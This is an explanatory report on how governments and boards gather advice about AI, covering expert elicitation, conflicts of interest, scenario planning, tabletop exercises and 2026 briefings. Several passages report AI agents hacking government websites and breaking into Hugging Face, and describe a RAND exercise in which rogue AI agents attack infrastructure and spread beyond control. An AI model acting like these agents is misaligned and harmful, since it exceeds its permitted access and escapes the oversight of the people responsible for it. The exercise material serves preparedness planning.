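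In the project's first year, teams outperformed individuals by 23%, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. A 2016 analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues found that training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6% to 11% over four years. But the project didn't build its teams from different professions, so these results are better evidence for discussion and training than for mixing disciplines.

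The reanalysis *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes even that. It estimates each participant's underlying skill from the pattern of their forecasts, and argues that uncontrolled differences between the conditions affected the original conclusions. For example, forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when to update, so a better score does not necessarily mean better judgement. A panel that copies the project's methods should therefore score its own forecasts.

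### A four-step procedure for collecting estimates

Even a well-chosen panel can give a poor estimate if everyone follows the most senior person. Structured elicitation reduces this risk by using a fixed procedure to collect and combine judgements. One well-tested version is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), developed by Mark Burgman and other researchers.

The insurer could use it before paying for a trial. A facilitator would write a precise question, such as how many of a given set of 1,000 claims the model will misread if it processes each once. The facilitator would also define "misread" and recruit, say, a tester, a claims manager, a data engineer and a doctor.

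1. **Investigate.** Each adviser studies the background material and privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number, a best estimate, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the extremes. The claims manager might say 15, 60, 30 and 60%. The facilitator converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, such as 90%, by stretching them. Here that means multiplying the distances from the best estimate by 90/60, which gives a range of 7.5 to 75.
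2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and asks for reasons why the answer could be higher or lower. The advisers might discover that the doctor counted illegible scans as misread and the engineer did not. They don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each adviser privately answers the same questions again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the second set of answers, and reports the range of opinion along with the average. Some versions give more weight to advisers who did well on test questions with known answers.

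In the private first round, each adviser writes down an independent view before hearing the others, so that they don't copy one another's errors. Later discussion can still lead them to share some errors, but it also corrects misunderstandings and spreads facts that only one person knew.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a study published in 2018. They asked 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the estimates with what happened. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat the individuals', and discussion improved both. The answers were known within a short time, so the test can't show that the protocol would work for estimating the effects of AI in 2050.

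### A panel played by one language model

Such a panel takes weeks to run and needs busy people to take part. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, propose replacing it with a language model that plays all the members. They demonstrate the idea on Germany's energy transition, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and one of the two researchers works at Google.

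The model first played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, each with three possible states. They scored how strongly each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of another. A computer program used the scores to generate 10,000 possible paths to 2050. The model next played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and consumers, who chose one path. Finally, it played three modellers, who turned that path into numbers such as carbon prices.

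Ross and Ross say the method takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to repeat, which could help countries that can't afford expert panels. It also leaves a fuller record than most human panels do, with a transcript of more than 250,000 words in which readers can trace the stated reason for every score.

But the five simulated experts all come from the same model and training data, so their errors are probably highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of five advisers' estimates has an expected squared error of 0.92σ², barely better than the σ² of a single adviser. Ross and Ross told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but this can vary their wording without making their evidence independent. They also required a consensus on every item, which removes the spread a minister could use to judge how uncertain the answer is.

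They mention that several different models could play the experts instead, but that would help only partly. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Ross and Ross don't compare their panel's judgements with those of human experts or with later events, so there is no evidence yet that the panel is accurate. The simulated stakeholders are more troubling, because they reached an agreement as their instructions required, whereas a real union can reject a compromise and explain its objection to the press. The organisers also instructed the stakeholders to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and so made part of the value judgement in advance.

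A ministry could sensibly use a simulated panel to draft questions or look for factors that its human advisers had missed. Ross and Ross allow for people to intervene at every stage. A further problem with using a simulated panel for advice on AI regulation is that the ministry would be relying on the product of a company that the regulation would bind.

### Britain's pandemic advice

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives the UK government scientific advice in emergencies. During the pandemic it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to the second report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). The chairs recruited experts in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, and set up specialist groups on subjects such as social care. SAGE advised only on science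 and aimed to give ministers a single consensus view.

SAGE's members were less varied than one might expect from their number. According to the key themes reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry found no systematic process for ensuring sufficiently broad scientific expertise, and SAGE recruited through existing professional networks. People recruited this way are more likely to share assumptions. The BBC reported that key advisers later admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. A broader group might have made the same mistakes, since the early data were poor.

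Ministers received economic advice separately. The Treasury did its own analysis, which was much less open to outside scrutiny than SAGE's, and chose not to use models that combine the epidemic with the economy, according to the Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19?*. Combined models matter because people stop going to restaurants when infections rise, even when restaurants are allowed to open. An estimate that attributes all the lost trade to a lockdown will therefore exaggerate its cost.

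Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, told the Inquiry that it was difficult to know what modelling the Treasury's claims were based on. In a diary entry quoted by The Independent, he called one Treasury forecast "pure dogma and wrong throughout". Vallance was not neutral, since SAGE was the other main source of advice, but Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked in government, also criticised the lack of economic modelling.

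Robert Harrison, an official who had come from national security, was surprised that domestic policy had no equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which combines intelligence into a single assessment for ministers. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that SAGE partly did this for science, but that no existing institution combined all the types of evidence.

Adding a few economists to SAGE would not have solved this problem, because virologists estimating how fast a virus spreads and economists estimating lost income can contribute little to each other's work. Ministers needed both estimates for the same set of options, with assumptions that the other group could check. A government deciding whether to delay an AI model needs the same from its testers and economists.

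Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists open recruitment of experts to SAGE among the Inquiry's recommendations. The UK Government response of March 2026 also covers recommendations for a register of experts and the publication of technical advice. Open recruitment should reduce shared errors among the scientists, and publication would let outsiders find some of the errors that remain. Neither ensures that anyone compares the health benefits of a measure with the harm it does to children's schooling.

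### Advisers with a stake in the answer

Executives at AI developers know more about unreleased models than almost anyone, and they have billions of dollars at stake in how AI is regulated. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, one of the president's advisers on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Sacks argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of such rules but companies that make many small models can't.

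The argument about fixed costs is reasonable, whatever Amodei's motives. One possible answer is to apply the rules only above a certain size or capability, though safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests of his own. In 2025 the White House waived conflict-of-interest rules for him so that he could work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some related investments. A legislator who excluded everyone with a stake would lose both the proposal and the best objection to it.

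Critics also doubt the developers' warnings about their own products. In Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, called the two companies' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", a reference to their planned share listings. Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for years. Amodei also wrote that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Such a delay is a disadvantage in a race, but outsiders have only the company's account of its length and the reason for it.

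Consultancies can work for both a regulator and the companies it regulates. In 2022 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked both for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and for opioid manufacturers, sometimes at the same time. McKinsey said its FDA work had concerned administration, not particular drugs. But advice on how a regulator organises its reviews can still be valuable to a company whose products the regulator reviews. An AI regulator should ask a consultancy which AI developers are its clients, and a board should ask which developers' products the firm sells or installs.

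Members of Congress have small staffs with few technical specialists, so many accept fellows whose salaries are paid by outside organizations. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mainly by the foundation Open Philanthropy, had placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the foundation had ties to leading developers and that its concern with catastrophic risk would draw attention away from present harms. Horizon said that its funders didn't choose the fellows or their placements. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies had helped to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate.

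Even if fellows are honest, the choice of programme may have selected them for their interest in certain risks. If most of a legislature's AI specialists come from programmes with the same funder, their errors may also be correlated. But without the fellows, many legislators would have to rely on lobbyists.

### Access or independence

Advisers with the least at stake often know little about a new model. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed could learn more. Conrad Stosz, former head of the US government's testing institute, asked whether they could investigate thoroughly and remain independent. He also pointed out that the companies were choosing their own evaluators and not asking for more oversight by the institute, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Amodei's November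 proposals go further because they would require audits by law.

Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation organisation that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transluce could gain from a requirement to use outside evaluators. In September, it revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. So an evaluator can work with a developer and still publish an embarrassing finding about it, but we can't tell from one case how often evaluators keep quiet to protect their access.

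A decision-maker can ask an adviser with inside access to report what happened and an adviser with no ties to the company to interpret it. The independent adviser needs the original test records, because the insider's summary could leave out the failures.

### Disclosure, recusal, opposing advisers and public money

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the simplest remedy, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The guessers allowed for the disclosed bias, but not enough, and their guesses rose from about $16.80 to $18.10. Disclosure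 may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could avoid a conflict did so more often when they would have had to disclose it.

Recusing advisers who have a conflict, so that they take no part in the decision, has a small measured effect. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of FDA advisory committees on drugs between 2001 and 2004. Someone disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of the members were recused. Leaving out the conflicted members would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would never have reversed the majority.

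The kind of tie also matters. In a 2014 study of FDA votes, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company under review had a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for members generally. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. By that reasoning, a board should worry more about an adviser who works for OpenAI alone than about one who works for several developers, at least when choosing a supplier. But an adviser paid by all the developers has the larger conflict when the question is whether to regulate them at all. Advisers who recuse themselves from a decision can still provide information. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could answer the insurer's technical questions and then leave before the directors discuss the contract.

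Choosing advisers with opposing interests can work better than looking for one with no stake in the decision. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in a 1986 paper that competition between interested parties can lead even a poorly informed decision-maker to the right choice, provided that the parties know the relevant facts and can't lie about them. A developer and its critics don't meet that condition, because the developer has most of the facts. Opposing advisers would therefore need equal access to the test results. The decision-maker also shouldn't just average the two sides' estimates, because one side may be exaggerating more than the other.

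Public funding removes the need to please a company. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies with other sponsors. For AI advice, governments could pay for testing institutes, fellows and the time of academic experts. Many academics who advised on the pandemic were unpaid.

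But publicly funded advisers depend on politicians. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972, with a governing board split equally between the two parties. The office wrote hundreds of reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995 in a round of budget cuts. A legislature that wanted a similar office for AI could fund it for several years at a time, so that its staff could publish an unwelcome report without risking next year's budget.

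## How scenario workshops and tabletop exercises work

A board may have to choose between options whose results depend on events that nobody can forecast well, even if a panel of experts can estimate how often a model will make mistakes. In a scenario workshop, participants test each option against several possible futures, while in a tabletop exercise they play the people who have to respond as one future unfolds. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the French government, the US military and the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. The oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

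### From a decision to three futures

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI system to write clinical notes and draft letters to patients. It could commit all its hospitals to one supplier for five years, sign a staged contract that starts with two hospitals, with the option to leave each year, or wait. Participants begin the workshop by writing down this decision, the options and the deadline. This step depends most on executives and a lawyer who knows which contracts the group is free to sign. Without a specific decision to work on, participants tend to have a discussion about the future of AI that nobody can use.

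Next, the participants list the driving forces, which are the outside developments that could change how well each option works. The list might include the abilities of new models, their price, privacy law, patients' trust and a shortage of nurses. Having people from different fields helps most at this step. An AI researcher may suggest that a new model could make the supplier's software unnecessary, an economist may suggest that the supplier could raise its prices once customers depend on it, and a nurse may suggest that colleagues could stop checking the notes.

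The participants then choose two forces that are both important and uncertain, and use them as the axes of a grid. Population ageing is important, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it belongs in every scenario rather than on an axis. Forecasters can help by identifying which forces are hardest to predict. The hospital group picks the speed of AI progress and whether ordinary customers can use the best models. Customers can lose access, as Anthropic's did when the export-control directive shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

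The two axes give four combinations. The group merges the two slow-progress combinations, because losing the newest models would matter little if they were hardly better than the old ones. That leaves three scenarios: fast progress, fast progress with the best models withheld, and slow progress. Participants write a page or two about each, explaining how the world got there and what a working day in the hospitals is like. AI researchers check that the technical events could happen in the order described, economists check the prices and staffing, and clinicians describe the wards.

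Chermack and colleagues call the standard method "intuitive logics" because it relies on informed judgement to produce a few contrasting stories. Using only two axes makes the stories easy to remember but leaves a lot out. The UK Government Office for Science used five uncertainties in its scenarios for AI in 2030: what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how countries get on. A group that prefers two axes can still test its favourite option against a shock the axes don't cover, such as a cyberattack on the supplier.

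### Regret, expected value and the worst case

The directors now score each option in each scenario, using points that combine money with benefits to patients. Accountants can estimate the costs, and clinicians can estimate the effects on care. An ethicist can ask how many points the directors would deduct for a missed diagnosis, and whether they would accept that number if they were the patients. Everyone should score privately before the discussion, as in structured elicitation.

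| Option | Fast progress | Fast progress, models withheld | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 100 | −60 | −20 | 70 |
| Staged contract | 70 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| Waiting | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If the best models are withheld, waiting has the best score, 10, and commitment scores −60, so commitment has a regret of 70. Its regret is 0 with fast progress and 40 with slow progress. For fast progress, slow progress and withheld models, in that order, the staged contract has regrets of 30, 20 and 10, and waiting has regrets of 100, 0 and 0.

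A board that wants to limit its largest regret should therefore choose the staged contract. If the directors can tolerate a score of −10, it is the robust option, one that does acceptably in every scenario though it may not be the best in any.

Suppose forecasters give the three scenarios probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The expected value of commitment is 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−20) = 60. This is higher than the expected value of the staged contract, which is 50, or of waiting, which is 5. A very cautious board might instead compare only the worst result of each option. It would then wait, because waiting never scores below 0.

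Expected value is the better rule if the probabilities come from people with a good record on similar questions and the group could survive the bad outcome. It especially suits an organisation that makes many such decisions, because its gains and losses will partly even out. Regret is more useful when nobody can defend the probabilities and the decision is large and hard to reverse. A five-year contract for every hospital fits that description fairly well.

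The directors can also work out how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the answer. If the probability of slow progress stays at 20%, commitment has the higher expected value as long as the probability of withheld models is below 22.5%. A forecast of 10% therefore doesn't have to be exactly right. But if a panel's estimates range from 5% to 40%, they fall on both sides of that threshold, and the case for commitment is weak.

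The regret rule also has a flaw, because adding an option that the board rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the supplier also offers a ten-year exclusive deal that would score 150, −100 and −60. The deal's largest regret is 110, so a board following the rule would reject it. But the deal raises the best score under fast progress to 150, which increases the staged contract's largest regret to 80. The board would now choose commitment, whose largest regret is still 70, even though neither contract has changed.

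The workshop may be most valuable when it leads to a better option. The −60 comes largely from paying for a system that has stopped improving. If the lawyer could negotiate a right to leave when the supplier withholds its newest models, and this raised the score to −20 without changing the other scores, the largest regret from committing would fall to 40 and the expected value would rise to 64. Chermack and colleagues describe research by Smit and Moraitis on the same tension between flexibility and commitment, including the example of a staged airport expansion. Waiting keeps options open, but moving early can discourage rivals or bring information that others don't have.

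### Signs that call for a review

The last step is to name the signs that would make the directors reconsider. The hospital group might review its contract if the supplier withdraws a model for more than a week, if an independent test shows that a cheaper model makes no more errors, or if another hospital group reports large savings. AI testers can say which signs reflect a real change in ability, and forecasters can word them so that everyone agrees on whether they have occurred. A named manager should watch each one.

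RAND's 2026 review of methods for predicting AGI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly recommends that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios, without building plans around a single date. It says governments should prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also recommends tying plans to observable triggers. For example, a government that assumes AGI is decades away should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

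The researchers warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and other tests that would once have seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. Officials may also ignore the next sign. A sensible compromise is for a sign to trigger a small, reversible step and a review with a fixed deadline. The hospital group, for instance, could stop adding hospitals to the contract until the directors have met.

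The signs that should trigger action depend on the policy. The RAND researchers say that security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the model is not yet on sale. Help for displaced workers can begin when job losses appear, but retraining programmes take years to build, so governments must start on them earlier. Some investments make sense on any timeline, such as hiring technical staff and learning to test models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a robust option for the United States as a whole. The country would give priority to avoiding strategic disaster and keeping future choices open, rather than trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

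Preparation can also be excessive. The RAND review acknowledges that almost any precaution looks worthwhile compared with a possible catastrophe, while the harm from bad regulation, such as research that nobody starts, is hard to see.

The review discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the sources and revised the drafts repeatedly. They caught invented references, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. Some errors may remain. One chapter reports that two models scored about 85% and 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of the puzzle-game benchmark. This seems inconsistent with a table in the next chapter that puts models "well below expert level" on the same test. People make such mistakes too, but the developers of the three models have a stake in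 how governments prepare for AGI, so a ministry should check any important figure at its original source.

### Playing through a crisis

In a workshop, participants can see all the scenarios and compare them at leisure. In a tabletop exercise, they know only what the facilitator has told them so far, and they have to decide before more news arrives.

The hospital group's exercise might begin at 6 p.m. on a Friday with a message that the supplier has disabled its model. The head of IT proposes switching to an older version. The medical director asks whether anyone has tested that version on children's records, and the lawyer isn't sure the contract allows the switch. Each had assumed that one of the others had the authority to approve it. The facilitator then announces that two wards have run out of paper forms.

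The payoff table would not have revealed any of this. An exercise can expose missing information, unclear authority and conflicting plans, and many of these are easy to fix. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because the facilitator decided that it would happen.

RAND has run hundreds of AI exercises for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for ten to 16 people, who take part without preparation. They play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Smith and colleagues chose a crisis scenario because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to specific incidents.

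In one RAND exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one official among its 12 people.

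All four groups found that their response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example near Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought the United States could hardly do both at once. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

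Participants also didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting them all down. These questions may be the exercise's most useful findings, because officials can investigate them even if they don't believe the scenario will happen.

RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The needs identified included better monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread and earlier warning of biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers an exercise on another crisis, which RAND ran six times.

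Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about an AI race. Participants play AI developers and governments, such as those of the United States and China, all trying to build AI that would transform society. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and gained firmer rules in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from 30 early games and proposed role-play as a way to find critical decision points and gaps in research. Facilitators later reviewed 43 games held over four years and concluded that races were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. These conclusions are the impressions of people who ran the game, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison by outsiders would be.

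Exercises can also help people write scenarios. AI 2027, a detailed story about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its team has since run exercises that start from the published story, with participants playing political leaders, company executives and the AI systems themselves. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* called its findings preliminary but urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

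### How the scenarios have aged

The Robot Insurgency scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no attack like the one it describes in Los Angeles happened in those months. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident was far smaller, but it made the idea of AI agents attacking an outside organisation much less speculative than when the participants met.

The theme of Intelligence Rising has aged well, though its details less so. Its facilitators named Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as examples of the developers in the race, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were at the centre of most of the disputes of 2026. A minister who had played the game would have recognised the pressures but might have expected different companies to be involved.

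AI 2027 sets its decisive events in 2027, so at the end of November 2026 it was too early to judge the scenario as a whole. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote a scenario in 2021. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They chose those examples themselves, and a fair assessment would also count the predictions that were wrong.

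Scenarios of slow progress now look the least plausible. In "AI Disappoints", one of five scenarios the Government Office for Science published in 2023, the best systems of 2030 are only slightly better than those of 2023, which already looks very unlikely. In another, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company launches a system it describes as AGI, and the arguments over GPT-6 Astra's test scores somewhat resemble this. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes a "Plateau" in which the models of 2026 still fail at basic reasoning. That was defensible in March, but by September the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores had made it hard to defend.

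The hospital group should still keep a slow-progress scenario, because progress could slow from its new, higher level. But it should rewrite the starting point and give every scenario an expiry date, perhaps six months ahead.

### Vivid stories and built-in findings

A detailed story is easier to remember than a probability, and readers may mistake it for a prediction. Extra details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

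When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was its authors' mode for AGI, the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2028. Even the RAND review may be comparing an earlier mode with a later median when it reports that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. If so, part of the apparent change comes from the change of measure.

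A government that believes a scenario may help to bring it about, for example by joining a race that it thinks has already started. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that forecasts can become self-fulfilling in this way. Decision-makers should therefore read several scenarios written in equal detail, with any probabilities on a separate page. AI 2027 has a grim ending and a more hopeful one, but both start from roughly the same premises, and neither covers slow progress.

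An exercise's findings may also reflect its designers' assumptions. The RAND exercise hid the attacker's identity, and participants concluded that the government needs to identify attackers faster. Intelligence Rising casts participants as rivals in a race, and its facilitators concluded that races are dangerous. Both conclusions may be true, but the exercises are weak evidence for them. The clash between the responses to China and to a rogue AI is a better finding, because participants had to work it out for themselves.

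Designers can check for this by changing one assumption and running the exercise again. RAND could tell half the groups at the start who was responsible. If those groups got stuck on how to shut down infected machines, attribution might not be the main obstacle. RAND made small changes between its four runs, but it did so to sharpen the discussion, not to test an assumption. It would also help to publish the briefing materials, invite someone who doubts the premise to help write them, and list separately what the designers supplied and what the participants added.

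Leaders may reject a scenario that threatens their plans. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the centre's leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign space programmes. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected them and wrote their own, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020, a private company carried NASA astronauts into orbit. The study's lead researcher, who spent more than thirty years at NASA, credits the exercise with later partnerships and the creation of a chief technologist post, though the centre might have made those changes anyway. Leaders who help choose the axes may find it harder to dismiss the results.

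Others accept the scenarios but do nothing with them. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Many of the companies treated the work as a formality. Most gave little detail about their assumptions, and only some could point to a change in investment or risk management. The hospital group could make this harder to hide by recording each director's preferred contract before and after the workshop.

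## What happens when decision-makers are briefed

Organisers of briefings for decision-makers usually report who came and how worried they seemed. It is much harder to find out whether anyone then acted differently. Two briefings on advanced AI in September 2026, and a longer campaign in the British Parliament, drew influential people and strong statements of concern but led to little traceable action.

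### An hour with senators

On 16 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The organisers had not scheduled anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

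The briefing was private, so outsiders have to judge it by what participants said afterwards. Hinton wanted developers to slow down, and he told lawmakers they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders sensed growing urgency among members of Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

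The briefing may not have caused that urgency. Members of both parties had already expressed alarm at a House roundtable in April, which AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

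A week after the Senate briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The briefing does not appear to have prompted the bill, because Sanders had announced it the day before Hinton spoke (The National, *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders*, 2026). By 10 September, senators from both parties were preparing a separate safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

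On 29 September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By 4 December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some with bipartisan support. Proposals included mandatory incident reports and continuous independent testing of the most advanced models. Members still disagreed about what a final law should include, and Sanders's ban remained a proposal, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

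Less than three months is a short time in which to judge a briefing to legislators. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, the House had only four working days left when Congress returned on 14 September before members went home to campaign. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so the briefing may yet contribute to a law. But the main precedent isn't encouraging. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

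### Four speakers at the Security Council

On 23 September, the UN Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue. France called the session, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The governments that mattered most sent representatives, including Britain's foreign secretary, China's UN ambassador and Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser.

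Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for a shared system for reporting serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio wanted countries to agree on what counts as an incident and Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei also called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman and Amodei run companies that such standards would bind, and perhaps protect from smaller rivals. Delangue disagreed with them about the main danger, which he thought was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between large companies and everyone else, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

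Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) describes the governments' replies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public couldn't be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation. Kratsios opposed any global regulator and wanted cooperation limited mostly to sharing good practice. The meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

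The speakers had little chance of changing the American position. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents, which was close to what three of the speakers had requested. The Korea Times reports that the two governments were already discussing one before the leaders met, so the session probably didn't cause the agreement, though it may have made it easier to defend.

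### A campaign in Westminster

ControlAI, a London-based nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024. Its staff met them individually and asked each to support a short public statement. The statement warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

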